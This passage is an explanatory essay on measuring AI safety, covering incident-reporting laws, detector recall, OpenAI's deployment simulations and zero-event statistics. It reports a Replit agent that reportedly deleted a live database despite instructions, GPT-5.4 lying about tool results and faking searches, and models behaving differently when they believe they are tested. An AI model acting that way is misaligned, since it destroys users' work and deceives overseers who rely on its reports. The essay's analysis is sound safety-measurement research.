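Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the laws that require AI incident reports, as they stood in May 2026. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. No one has to combine or publish these reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a few leading developers. Both laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires public disclosure.

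These laws mainly affect the disclosure filter. A company that knows about a serious incident will have to tell the authorities. The laws do less about harms that nobody notices or connects with AI, and they leave out most everyday harm and most of the world's companies. The EU also requires some companies to monitor their products after release, but does not specify how to analyze the data. California's rules for autonomous vehicles are more useful for measuring safety because they also require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a rate.

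As with the hospitals, a new reporting law can also raise the number of reports without any change in safety, which interrupts the trend.

In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, to define kinds of AI incidents and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades and companies object less to sharing those than to documenting harm.

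### Finding failures without a denominator

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks and evaluating safeguards among the uses of incident reports. The databases lack the denominators and stable reporting needed to evaluate safeguards, but they can still reveal new risks, because one well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. Such a case also disproves any claim that a safeguard always works.

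In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. No attacker was involved. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures without an attacker and compared them with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 safety tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database unprompted. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding tests that vary an agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions with no attacker present.

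## Measuring AI safeguards from a company's usage logs

An AI company's usage logs include the number of conversations in which something could have gone wrong, which public incident databases lack. But nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies use detectors, often language models, to flag the ones that seem to break a rule. A conversation with a violation that the detector misses looks like any other in the log. The number of flags therefore depends on the detector as well as on what users and models do.

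Suppose a company handles a million conversations a month and introduces a new safeguard. Violations fall from 1,000 a month to 600. Over the same period, the recall of the company's violation detector, the share of true violations it catches, falls from 80 to 40 percent, perhaps because the safeguard changed the wording of replies and the detector was trained on the old wording.

| | Before | After | Change |
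|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| Violations | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | −50% |
| Flagged violations | 800 | 240 | −70% |

The company would report a fall of 70 percent when the true fall is 40 percent. Dividing by the number of conversations doesn't correct this error, because that number has not changed. A rise in recall could just as easily hide the improvement, as better reporting did with the hospitals' medication errors.

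The table leaves out false alarms. If the detector flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations, it adds about 1,000 false flags to each month's total. Total flags then fall from about 1,800 to 1,240, or 31 percent. Reviewers can remove false alarms by reading everything the detector flagged, but they can't find violations it missed that way.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose earlier test results looked suspicious. If researchers judge the earlier test only on patients who had a biopsy, the test seems to miss hardly anyone, because most of the people it missed never had a biopsy. Similarly, a company whose reviewers read only flagged conversations can work out how many flags are correct, but it can't measure recall.

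Analysts who also read a sample of unflagged conversations can still overstate recall if they pool them with the flagged ones. In the first month of the example, 200 violations are hidden among 999,200 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read all 800 flagged conversations and a random 10,000 of the others would expect to find two of the 200. Pooling the results gives a recall of 800 out of 802, or 99.8 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) measured this error in simulated patient records and found that pooling overstated recall by an average of 13 percentage points across 162 scenarios.

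Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" for a wider problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses a request, the company never learns what the user would have done with the answer.

A model trained on such data can rank the unseen cases backwards. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive heart test. They scored how well each model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 at predicting who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse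 than guessing, at predicting serious heart events within 30 days. Some of the drop may come from the difference in outcomes, which was unavoidable because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to collider bias. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore become a sign of disease. A misuse detector could learn a similar false association if reviewers read harmless-looking conversations only after somebody complained about the user. In the researchers' simulations, reweighting the cases using the information available to the model did not fix the problem. Reweighting by the true chance of selection did, but that chance depended on information the model didn't have. A company can know those chances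 if it picks the conversations at random.

### Auditing the unflagged conversations

The repair is to review a random sample of unflagged conversations and weight each violation found there by the number of conversations it stands for. Let $a$ be the number of flagged conversations that reviewers confirm as violations, $N$ the number of unflagged conversations, $m$ the number of those that reviewers sample, and $c$ the number of violations they find in the sample. Then

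$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{a}{a + \frac{N}{m}\,c}$$

In the example, each sampled conversation represents about 100 in the whole log, so two missed violations in the sample correspond to an estimated 200 in the log. The estimated recall is therefore 800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent, which matches the true recall.

An audit that finds only two missed violations on average gives an unreliable estimate of recall. Reviewers have a 14 percent chance of finding none, which would make recall look perfect, and if they find four, the estimate drops to 67 percent. In the second month the log contains 360 missed violations, so the same audit would find three or four on average. These audits are too small to show that recall has halved. To estimate the number of missed violations to within about 20 percent, reviewers need to find around 100 of them, which in the first month means reading half a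 million conversations.

Tang and colleagues tested such audits on 2,503 breast cancer patients whose outcomes they already knew. An algorithm had caught 63 percent of the cancers that returned within three years. The researchers repeatedly simulated an audit that covered every flagged patient and a random 125 of the others. On average, the estimates were only slightly too high, but 95 percent of them fell between 45 and 87 percent. Missed cases made up about 1.7 percent of the unflagged patients, compared with 0.02 percent of the unflagged conversations in the company example.

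Reviewers can save effort by sampling suspicious items more often and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A higher risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models makes an item more likely to be sampled but does not determine whether it counts as a violation, and every item has some chance of selection. This method raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, which is typically enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5 percent. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that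 relied on reports would see a different trend.

Using a risk score to choose which conversations to review helps less in finding what a detector missed, if the score tends to overlook the same violations. Suppose the detector missed 200 violations, with 150 among the 20,000 conversations it scored just below its threshold and 50 scattered among the other 979,200. Reviewing 5,000 conversations from each group, instead of 10,000 at random, cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 141 to 101. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scattered 50. In the study by Tang and colleagues, sampling by risk score narrowed the intervals by only about 4 percent when the score was strongly informative, and it did not consistently help on the real patients.

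A language model that labels the sample makes mistakes too, and with rare violations the false alarms matter most. Write $f$ for the share of innocent items it wrongly labels as violations and $r$ for its recall. The true rate is then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose 0.1 percent of items break the rules, the false positive rate $f$ is 0.1 percent, and the detection rate $r$ is 90 percent. The measured rate is then 0.19 percent, and about half of the apparent violations are false. The formula recovers the true rate of 0.1 percent. But an analyst who estimated $f$ at 0.12 percent would get 0.08 percent, so an error of 0.02 percentage points in $f$ could be mistaken for a 20 percent improvement in safety.

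Changing the labeler can matter far more. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, then had people check both flagged and unflagged transcripts and weighted the results. GPT-5.4 caught 74 percent of the cases in which a broken tool had spoiled the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17 percent. The intervals are wide because there were few confirmed cases. At those rates, switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cut the number of true cases found by more than three-quarters, with no change in the tests. The people checking could see the models' verdicts, so they may have missed flaws that the models missed.

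Social media companies have already had to explain changes of this kind. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose because measurement had improved, and views of such content had not increased. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that AI tools will help measure prevalence in later reports. A company can keep its figures comparable over time by storing its old samples and running the new labeler on them.

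Even an accurate trend does not show what caused it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It attributes a rise in violent content over the same period to events in the world. Both explanations may be right, but without a comparison group, it is also possible that the same events reduced nudity or that weaker enforcement increased violent content.

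### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had cut ChatGPT's undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives evidence from live traffic estimates, clinicians' ratings, and automated tests. The table shows how much undesired responses fell on each measure. The reductions for the automated tests are calculated from OpenAI's scores for good responses.

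| Topic | Live traffic, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated tests, against GPT-5 of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

The new model did better on all nine figures, which is decent evidence that the responses improved. The size of the improvement varies, partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. For psychosis and mania, the new model had 61 percent as many undesired responses as GPT-4o and 35 percent as many as the August model. It would be wrong to infer from these figures that the August model gave 74 percent more undesired responses than GPT-4o, because the first figure comes from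 difficult conversations that clinicians rated and the second from live traffic.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement on new topics. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Part of any gain may be regression to the mean. Rerunning the August model on the same prompts removes the effect of luck, but the prompts still target the older models' weaknesses, which a different model of equal quality might not share. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, undesired responses fell by 47 and 44 percent.

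The live-traffic figures measure what matters most to users, but they depend on a detector finding the sensitive conversations first. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01 percent of messages, and cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot for events this rare. The company has to accept false alarms to get useful recall. It also says its tools will keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable. The announcement gives no recall, sample size or margin of error for the live-traffic estimates.

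Low recall alone would not distort a percentage reduction if, in each period, the detector missed good and bad replies at the same rate. That condition can fail if the detector reads the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sensitive conversations get a bad reply, both before and after an update, and the detector at first finds half of each kind. The measured share of bad replies is 150 out of 500, or 30 percent. After the update, the good replies mention a helpline, which makes them easier to detect. The detector now finds 90 percent of the good replies but still only half of the bad ones. The measured share drops to 150 out of 780, or 19 percent, although just as many people got a bad reply.

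Clinicians avoid some of these problems because they read the responses themselves. But two clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and they rated a selection of difficult conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a method that keeps the conversations the same and changes only the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking checks it for 20 kinds of bad behavior, including lying about tool results and helping with violence. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on real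 traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Replaying holds the exposure term in the earlier formula constant and uses the same detector for both models, so a change in the count should come from the model. This is true only if the detector works equally well on both. Some of its checks rely on the model's written reasoning, so recall would fall if a later model's reasoning revealed less.

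The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the simulation's forecasts with results from "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had failed on them. When a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

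The comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where the prompts gave no prediction in either direction because no model failed on any of them. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the prompts 7 times. The 13 cases were also chosen for their larger changes, which nobody could do in advance because the size of a change is known only after release. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. In the 14 with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, both not far from chance.

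The simulation also forecasts actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better and others much worse.

| Bad behavior, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found after release |
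|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled. OpenAI would have done better by assuming that nothing would change. Across the 20 behaviors, the simulation beat that assumption 11 times, and its average accuracy was no better (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed a lot, but assuming no change is bound to do badly on those.

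To find out why the forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from real traffic must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team had generated the replies with different software from the live product. It has since fixed that mismatch, but tools such as web browsers remain hard to simulate.

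The forecasts in the table were revised after GPT-5.4 came out. The researchers registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected errors in the figures for both rival methods. One error had put the previous model's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which favored the simulation. With the corrections, the simulation's rate forecasts still beat those based on challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this result as a confirmed prediction.

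They also left a good deal of traffic out:

- temporary chats and conversations from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- business use through ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models
- traffic from OpenAI's own employees and from its coding tool, Codex
- conversations with file attachments
- conversations with models outside the "Thinking" line

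The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use, and a safeguard might work differently in a business customer's software. In a separate experiment, the team replayed about 120,000 of employees' coding sessions, using another model to imitate the tools. With the best version of the simulation, a model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

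The method uses ordinary conversations, which models rarely take for tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic and nearly 100 percent of conventional tests. This is an advantage over purpose-built tests if models behave better when they think they are being tested. Another advantage is that outsiders can try the method with public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would do better on a given behavior, and were right 64 percent of the time.

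The method cannot reliably measure severe but very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The rate of a typical behavior varied more over the weeks when OpenAI ran a single model than it did between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during those weeks. Even so, a company that compares the month before a safeguard with the month after should first check how much the rate moves in months when it introduces nothing new.

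### People and harms outside the logs

Replaying logged conversations with a new model shows how it answers people who have already asked, but not whether a safeguard stops people from asking, which is the equivalent of general deterrence. For example, if someone decides not to type a threat of violence because they heard that the company reports such threats to the police, the log doesn't record that decision.

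A safeguard can also drive away people who meant no harm. Suppose a log has 100 violations in 10,000 conversations. A strict new filter prevents 20 of them, but it also refuses so many innocent requests that users take 4,000 ordinary conversations to a competitor. The company now has 80 violations in about 6,000 conversations, so the rate has risen from 1 to 1.3 percent. Here the raw count describes the change in harm better than the rate does, because the filter also reduced the number of harmless conversations.

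People who do intend harm may also switch companies. In another invented case, users make 1,000 attempts a month to get dangerous help from company A, and 300 succeed. After A tightens its safeguards, users make 400 attempts a month there, and 40 succeed. Of the other 600 attempts, 200 never happen and 400 go to company B.

| | Successful attempts at A | Successful attempts at B by people who left A | Total |
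|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| After, if 40% succeed at B | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| After, if 70% succeed at B | 40 | 280 | 320 |

Company A's log shows an 87 percent fall whether B's safeguards are fairly good or poor, but the total falls by a third if they are fairly good and rises slightly if they are poor. Company A could legitimately say that its own product became safer, but a government that wants to know whether the public is safer also needs B's figures, collected with the same definitions. Even pooled logs would omit the use of models that people run on their own computers.

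Usage logs don't record what people do after a conversation ends. A grader can judge that a reply was dangerous, but not whether anyone acted on it. Someone in distress who closes the window after a good reply may have called a friend or given up on getting help. Follow-up surveys could reach some of these people, but the people harmed most would be the least likely to answer. To connect a safeguard with injuries or deaths, researchers would have to link usage to health records. This would raise serious privacy problems and require data on a very large number of users, because such outcomes are rare.

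### Bans and refusals as evidence of deterrence

Companies often publish the number of accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 for the following six months. The 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting* list 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, reported in July, for the first half of 2026.

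Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this is very weak evidence about deterrence. Anthropic may have had more users, more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. The definition of a ban may also have changed, since the pages for the first two periods mention only violations of the usage policy, while the later ones also list breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use the product. A count of zero would also be ambiguous, because it could result from a policy that deterred everyone or from a company not looking for violations.

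The number of social media posts taken down has the same weakness as a measure of violations, because it can fall when violations don't. Meta removed less content after it loosened its rules in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistaken removals in the United States fell by half, and that the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas. Violent and graphic content was an exception, with its prevalence rising from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09 percent, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

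Refusals are slightly more informative, because a company can measure separately how readily its model refuses. Suppose refusals of dangerous requests fall from 10,000 to 6,000 a month. If the model still refuses 80 percent of such requests, users made 12,500 of them before and 7,500 after, a fall of 40 percent. But if the company replays a fixed set of dangerous requests and finds that the refusal rate has dropped from 80 to 48 percent, users made 12,500 in both months and the model has become more permissive. The calculation assumes that the fixed set resembles what users currently ask. Even if requests did fall, users may have moved to another provider, or a news story that had prompted the requests may have ended.

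To credit the fall to deterrence, a company needs a similar group who did not face the penalty. The organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had something close to this in 2026. They assigned some papers to a conservative policy on reviewers' use of language models and others to a permissive one, and ran the same detector on both sets of reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detector flagged about 1.5 percent of roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy and about 2.9 percent of roughly 34,000 under the permissive policy, where a flag had no consequences.

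The flagged kind of use was about half as common under the stricter, conservative policy, which is what deterrence would produce. But the two groups were not fully comparable. Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their papers, as they did for 29 percent of those in the main track, and any of them who were also reviewers then had to work under it if asked. The detector also covered only one kind of violation, so the share of use it caught may have differed between the groups. If it caught half of all use under the permissive policy but only 30 percent under the conservative one, the true rates would be 5.8 and 5.0 percent, and the rate under the conservative policy would be 14 percent lower instead of 48 percent lower.

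## Interpreting a record with no disasters

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and there is no public record of an accidental nuclear explosion. People credit this to deterrence, careful engineering, a taboo on using the weapons, or luck. The estimates in earlier sections all started from recorded events. This record covers more than 80 years of exposure and contains no events, so nobody can calculate a rate and then correct it.

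### The risk that 80 clean years allow

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same, $p$, in every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of $n$ years without a war is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

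If an event has not occurred in n years, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its annual rate at about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For 80 years without a nuclear war, the limit is 3/80, or almost 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years would be about 31 percent, so the record is compatible with a high risk of nuclear war.

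In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) illustrate the rule with a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, but the upper limit on its risk is 1.8 percent, or 12 times the known risk of the old dye. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the limit down to the old dye's level.

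The rule also assumes that nobody picked the record because it was clean. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons at a time when many were claiming no deaths or complications in their operations. Suppose 1,000 surgeons each do 50 operations with a complication rate of 8 percent. About 15 of them will have no complications, by luck. If only those 15 publish, the rule will put the upper limit for each of them at 6 percent, which is below the true rate.

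For nuclear war, using a year as the unit also matters. If the risk has varied, the limit applies roughly to its average. A world with a 50 percent chance of war in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and a 1 percent chance in each of the other 79 years would still have had a 23 percent chance of avoiding war for all 80 years. The average is therefore a poor guide to next year's risk, which depends on the weapons and governments at that time.

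An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a prior, a statement of how likely each value of $p$ seemed before the data came in. A common kind of prior treats earlier knowledge as if it were $a$ events in $a+b$ trials. After $n$ more trials without an event, the chance of one on the next trial is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

Statisticians often represent knowing nothing with the prior $a=b=1$ or $a=b=0.5$. After 80 years without war, the first gives a 1.2 percent chance of war next year and the second gives 0.6 percent. With many events the choice would hardly matter, but with none it changes the answer by a factor of two. Both priors also put half the probability on values of $p$ above 50 percent, which nobody believes about a new dye. When Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on the old dye's record, the 95 percent limit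 for the new one fell from 1.8 to 0.11 percent.

Using the upper limit can also be the less cautious choice, because a high figure for one error can make another danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the test's false-positive rate was 3 in 13,000. With that limit, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent, but with the researchers' best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3 percent.

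### Evidence of low risk, but not of its cause

An analyst can compare how probable the record would be under different levels of risk instead of looking for a single estimate. If the risk of nuclear war were 3 percent a year, the probability of 80 years without one would be about 0.09. At 1 percent a year, it would be 0.45. The record is therefore about five times as likely under the lower risk, and someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 84 percent sure of the lower one.

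The record is much less useful for telling low risks apart. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the probability of 80 years without war is 0.92, only about twice as high as at 1 percent. But over the next 500 years, a risk of 0.1 percent a year would mean a 39 percent chance of war, while a risk of 1 percent a year would make war almost certain.

Nor does a low risk show that nuclear deterrence caused it. The table compares four invented accounts of the period since 1945.

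| Account | Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence cut the risk from 3 to 1 percent | 1% | 45% |
| The risk was 1 percent anyway, because no government wanted such a war | 1% | 45% |
| Deterrence raised the risk from 0.5 to 1 percent, by keeping weapons on alert | 1% | 45% |
| Deterrence had no effect on a risk of 3 percent | 3% | 9% |

The clean record is evidence against the last account, but researchers cannot use it to distinguish between the other three, in which deterrence helps, does nothing or does harm. To do that, they would need to know what the risk would have been without nuclear threats, which they cannot observe. Studying crises that ended peacefully is not enough, because it leaves out any challenges that deterrence prevented.

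### The anthropic shadow

A surgeon's clean record is weak evidence if surgeons with bad records don't report them. Some researchers argue that humanity's record has a similar defect, because nobody would be around to study a history in which everyone died. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on the past therefore understate the probability of any catastrophe that could have prevented us from existing. The "shadow" is the set of histories we could not have observed.

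Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability $P$, and if it does, humans survive with probability $Q$. Given that humans exist now, the probability that it happened is $PQ/(1-P+PQ)$. The true probability is larger than this by a factor of

$$\eta = \frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, the factor is 5.5. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people, and only 50 of them, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The actual chance of an eruption was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high. As $Q$ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't reliably estimate the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone from the past.

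They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards whose rate we infer from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. It matters less when we have evidence from elsewhere. For example, astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly and estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies.

The most practical dispute concerns whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that they would not, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival gives no reassurance, because we would find ourselves on a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were.

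### Whether survival counts as evidence

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that this reasoning leaves out half the evidence. People who exist today should expect to find few eruptions in their past, even on a dangerous planet. But a long line of ancestors is unlikely on a dangerous planet. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so over a long record the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true one.

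Suppose people have survived for 11 periods and find one eruption in their past. As in the example of the 1,000 planets, an eruption kills everyone 90 percent of the time. The risk of an eruption in each period is either 50 percent, as on the dangerous planets, or 1 in 11, the rate in their record.

| | Risk of 50% per period | Risk of 1 in 11 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
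| Chance of exactly one past eruption, among survivors | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one past eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Taken alone, the middle row favors the higher risk by about four to one, which is the anthropic shadow. But survival favors the lower risk by about 280 to one, and the two rows together favor it by about 72 to one, the same ratio as for a coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses. The deadliness of an eruption doesn't affect this ratio, because people on either kind of planet had the same 10 percent chance of surviving the one that occurred.

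The two sides disagree about whether to treat our survival as evidence or to assume it before looking at the evidence. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom assumed it, writing that the Earth's survival could not rule out even a disaster that sterilizes a typical region of space every 1,000 years, because we would find ourselves in a spot that had escaped however often it happened.

Thomas answers with an imaginary Martian named Jill, who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have found a dead planet and did not, so she should clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. Jack lives on Earth and has all of Jill's information. The only thing he knows that she does not is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of volcanic risk. Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what other evidence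 they could have had, so it does not matter that Jack could not have observed a dead Earth.

Ordinary survivorship bias works differently, as another of Thomas's examples shows. A researcher finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them ever had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless as evidence for the diet, because the researcher selected people who had already lived to 100. If the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence.

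A discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, an essay that also rejects the anthropic shadow, contains a fantasy version of the first case. A hero is summoned to a world that has already survived 1,079 attacks by the same enemy. If there are many such worlds and only the survivors can summon heroes, the hero should not infer that the enemy is weak, because someone from outside could only have been sent to a world that survived. On Thomas's view, our situation is different because we were not sent to the Earth from outside on the condition that it had survived.

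Thomas relies on a disputed assumption. He thinks people who know that an eruption has a chance $p$ should normally assign it probability $p$, without first adjusting for how many people would exist in each case. Someone could instead start from an imaginary state in which they know the chances but not who they are. If one possible world contains 10 people and another contains 100, learning "I am this particular person" then favors the smaller world by ten to one. By this reasoning, outcomes that leave fewer people become more probable than their known chances, so ordinary estimates of risk may need correcting. Thomas considers the everyday rule about chances more secure than any rule for people who have no idea who they are, but acknowledges that philosophers disagree.

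Counting our survival as ordinary evidence makes little practical difference in at least one case. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would destroy everything in its path. They used the date when the Earth formed to try to avoid the bias created by our own survival. They concluded, at 95 percent confidence, that the typical time between such events in our cosmic neighborhood is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts our survival as ordinary evidence and gets a figure of at least 4.5 billion years.

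For nuclear war since 1945, the dispute hardly matters. If the Goldsboro bomb described below had exploded in 1961, almost everyone on Earth would have survived. Even a war over Cuba in 1962 would very probably have left survivors able to record it. If $Q$ is 0.9 and $P$ is 0.5, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a factor of only 1.06. People who prefer to count how many observers remain, rather than ask whether any do, could set $Q$ at 0.5 for a war that would have halved the number of people alive today, and the factor would be 1.5. That correction is modest compared with the uncertainty in the record itself, which is consistent with anything from almost no risk to nearly 4 percent a year.

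### What near misses can add

When there are no disasters to count, many analysts study near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, use the term for good outcomes that depended on chance. They exclude last-minute heroic rescues and bad luck, such as narrowly missing a flight.

In one of the best-documented nuclear cases, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear weapons accidents, explains that three of the four switches in one bomb's arming sequence had triggered, and the last prevented a full-scale explosion. Other switches of the same type later turned out to be defective. As Drollette notes elsewhere, US defense secretary Robert McNamara told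 Pentagon officials in 1963 that they had avoided an explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

Near misses seem to offer the data that a clean record lacks, but counting them does not help by itself. Suppose there were $k$ near misses in 80 years and none became a disaster. They happened at a rate of $k/80$ a year, and by the rule of three, the chance that any one of them ends in disaster is at most about $3/k$. The upper limit on the annual risk is therefore

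$$\frac{k}{80} \times \frac{3}{k} = \frac{3}{80}$$

The number of near misses cancels out. Whether there were 30 or 300, the limit is still almost 4 percent.

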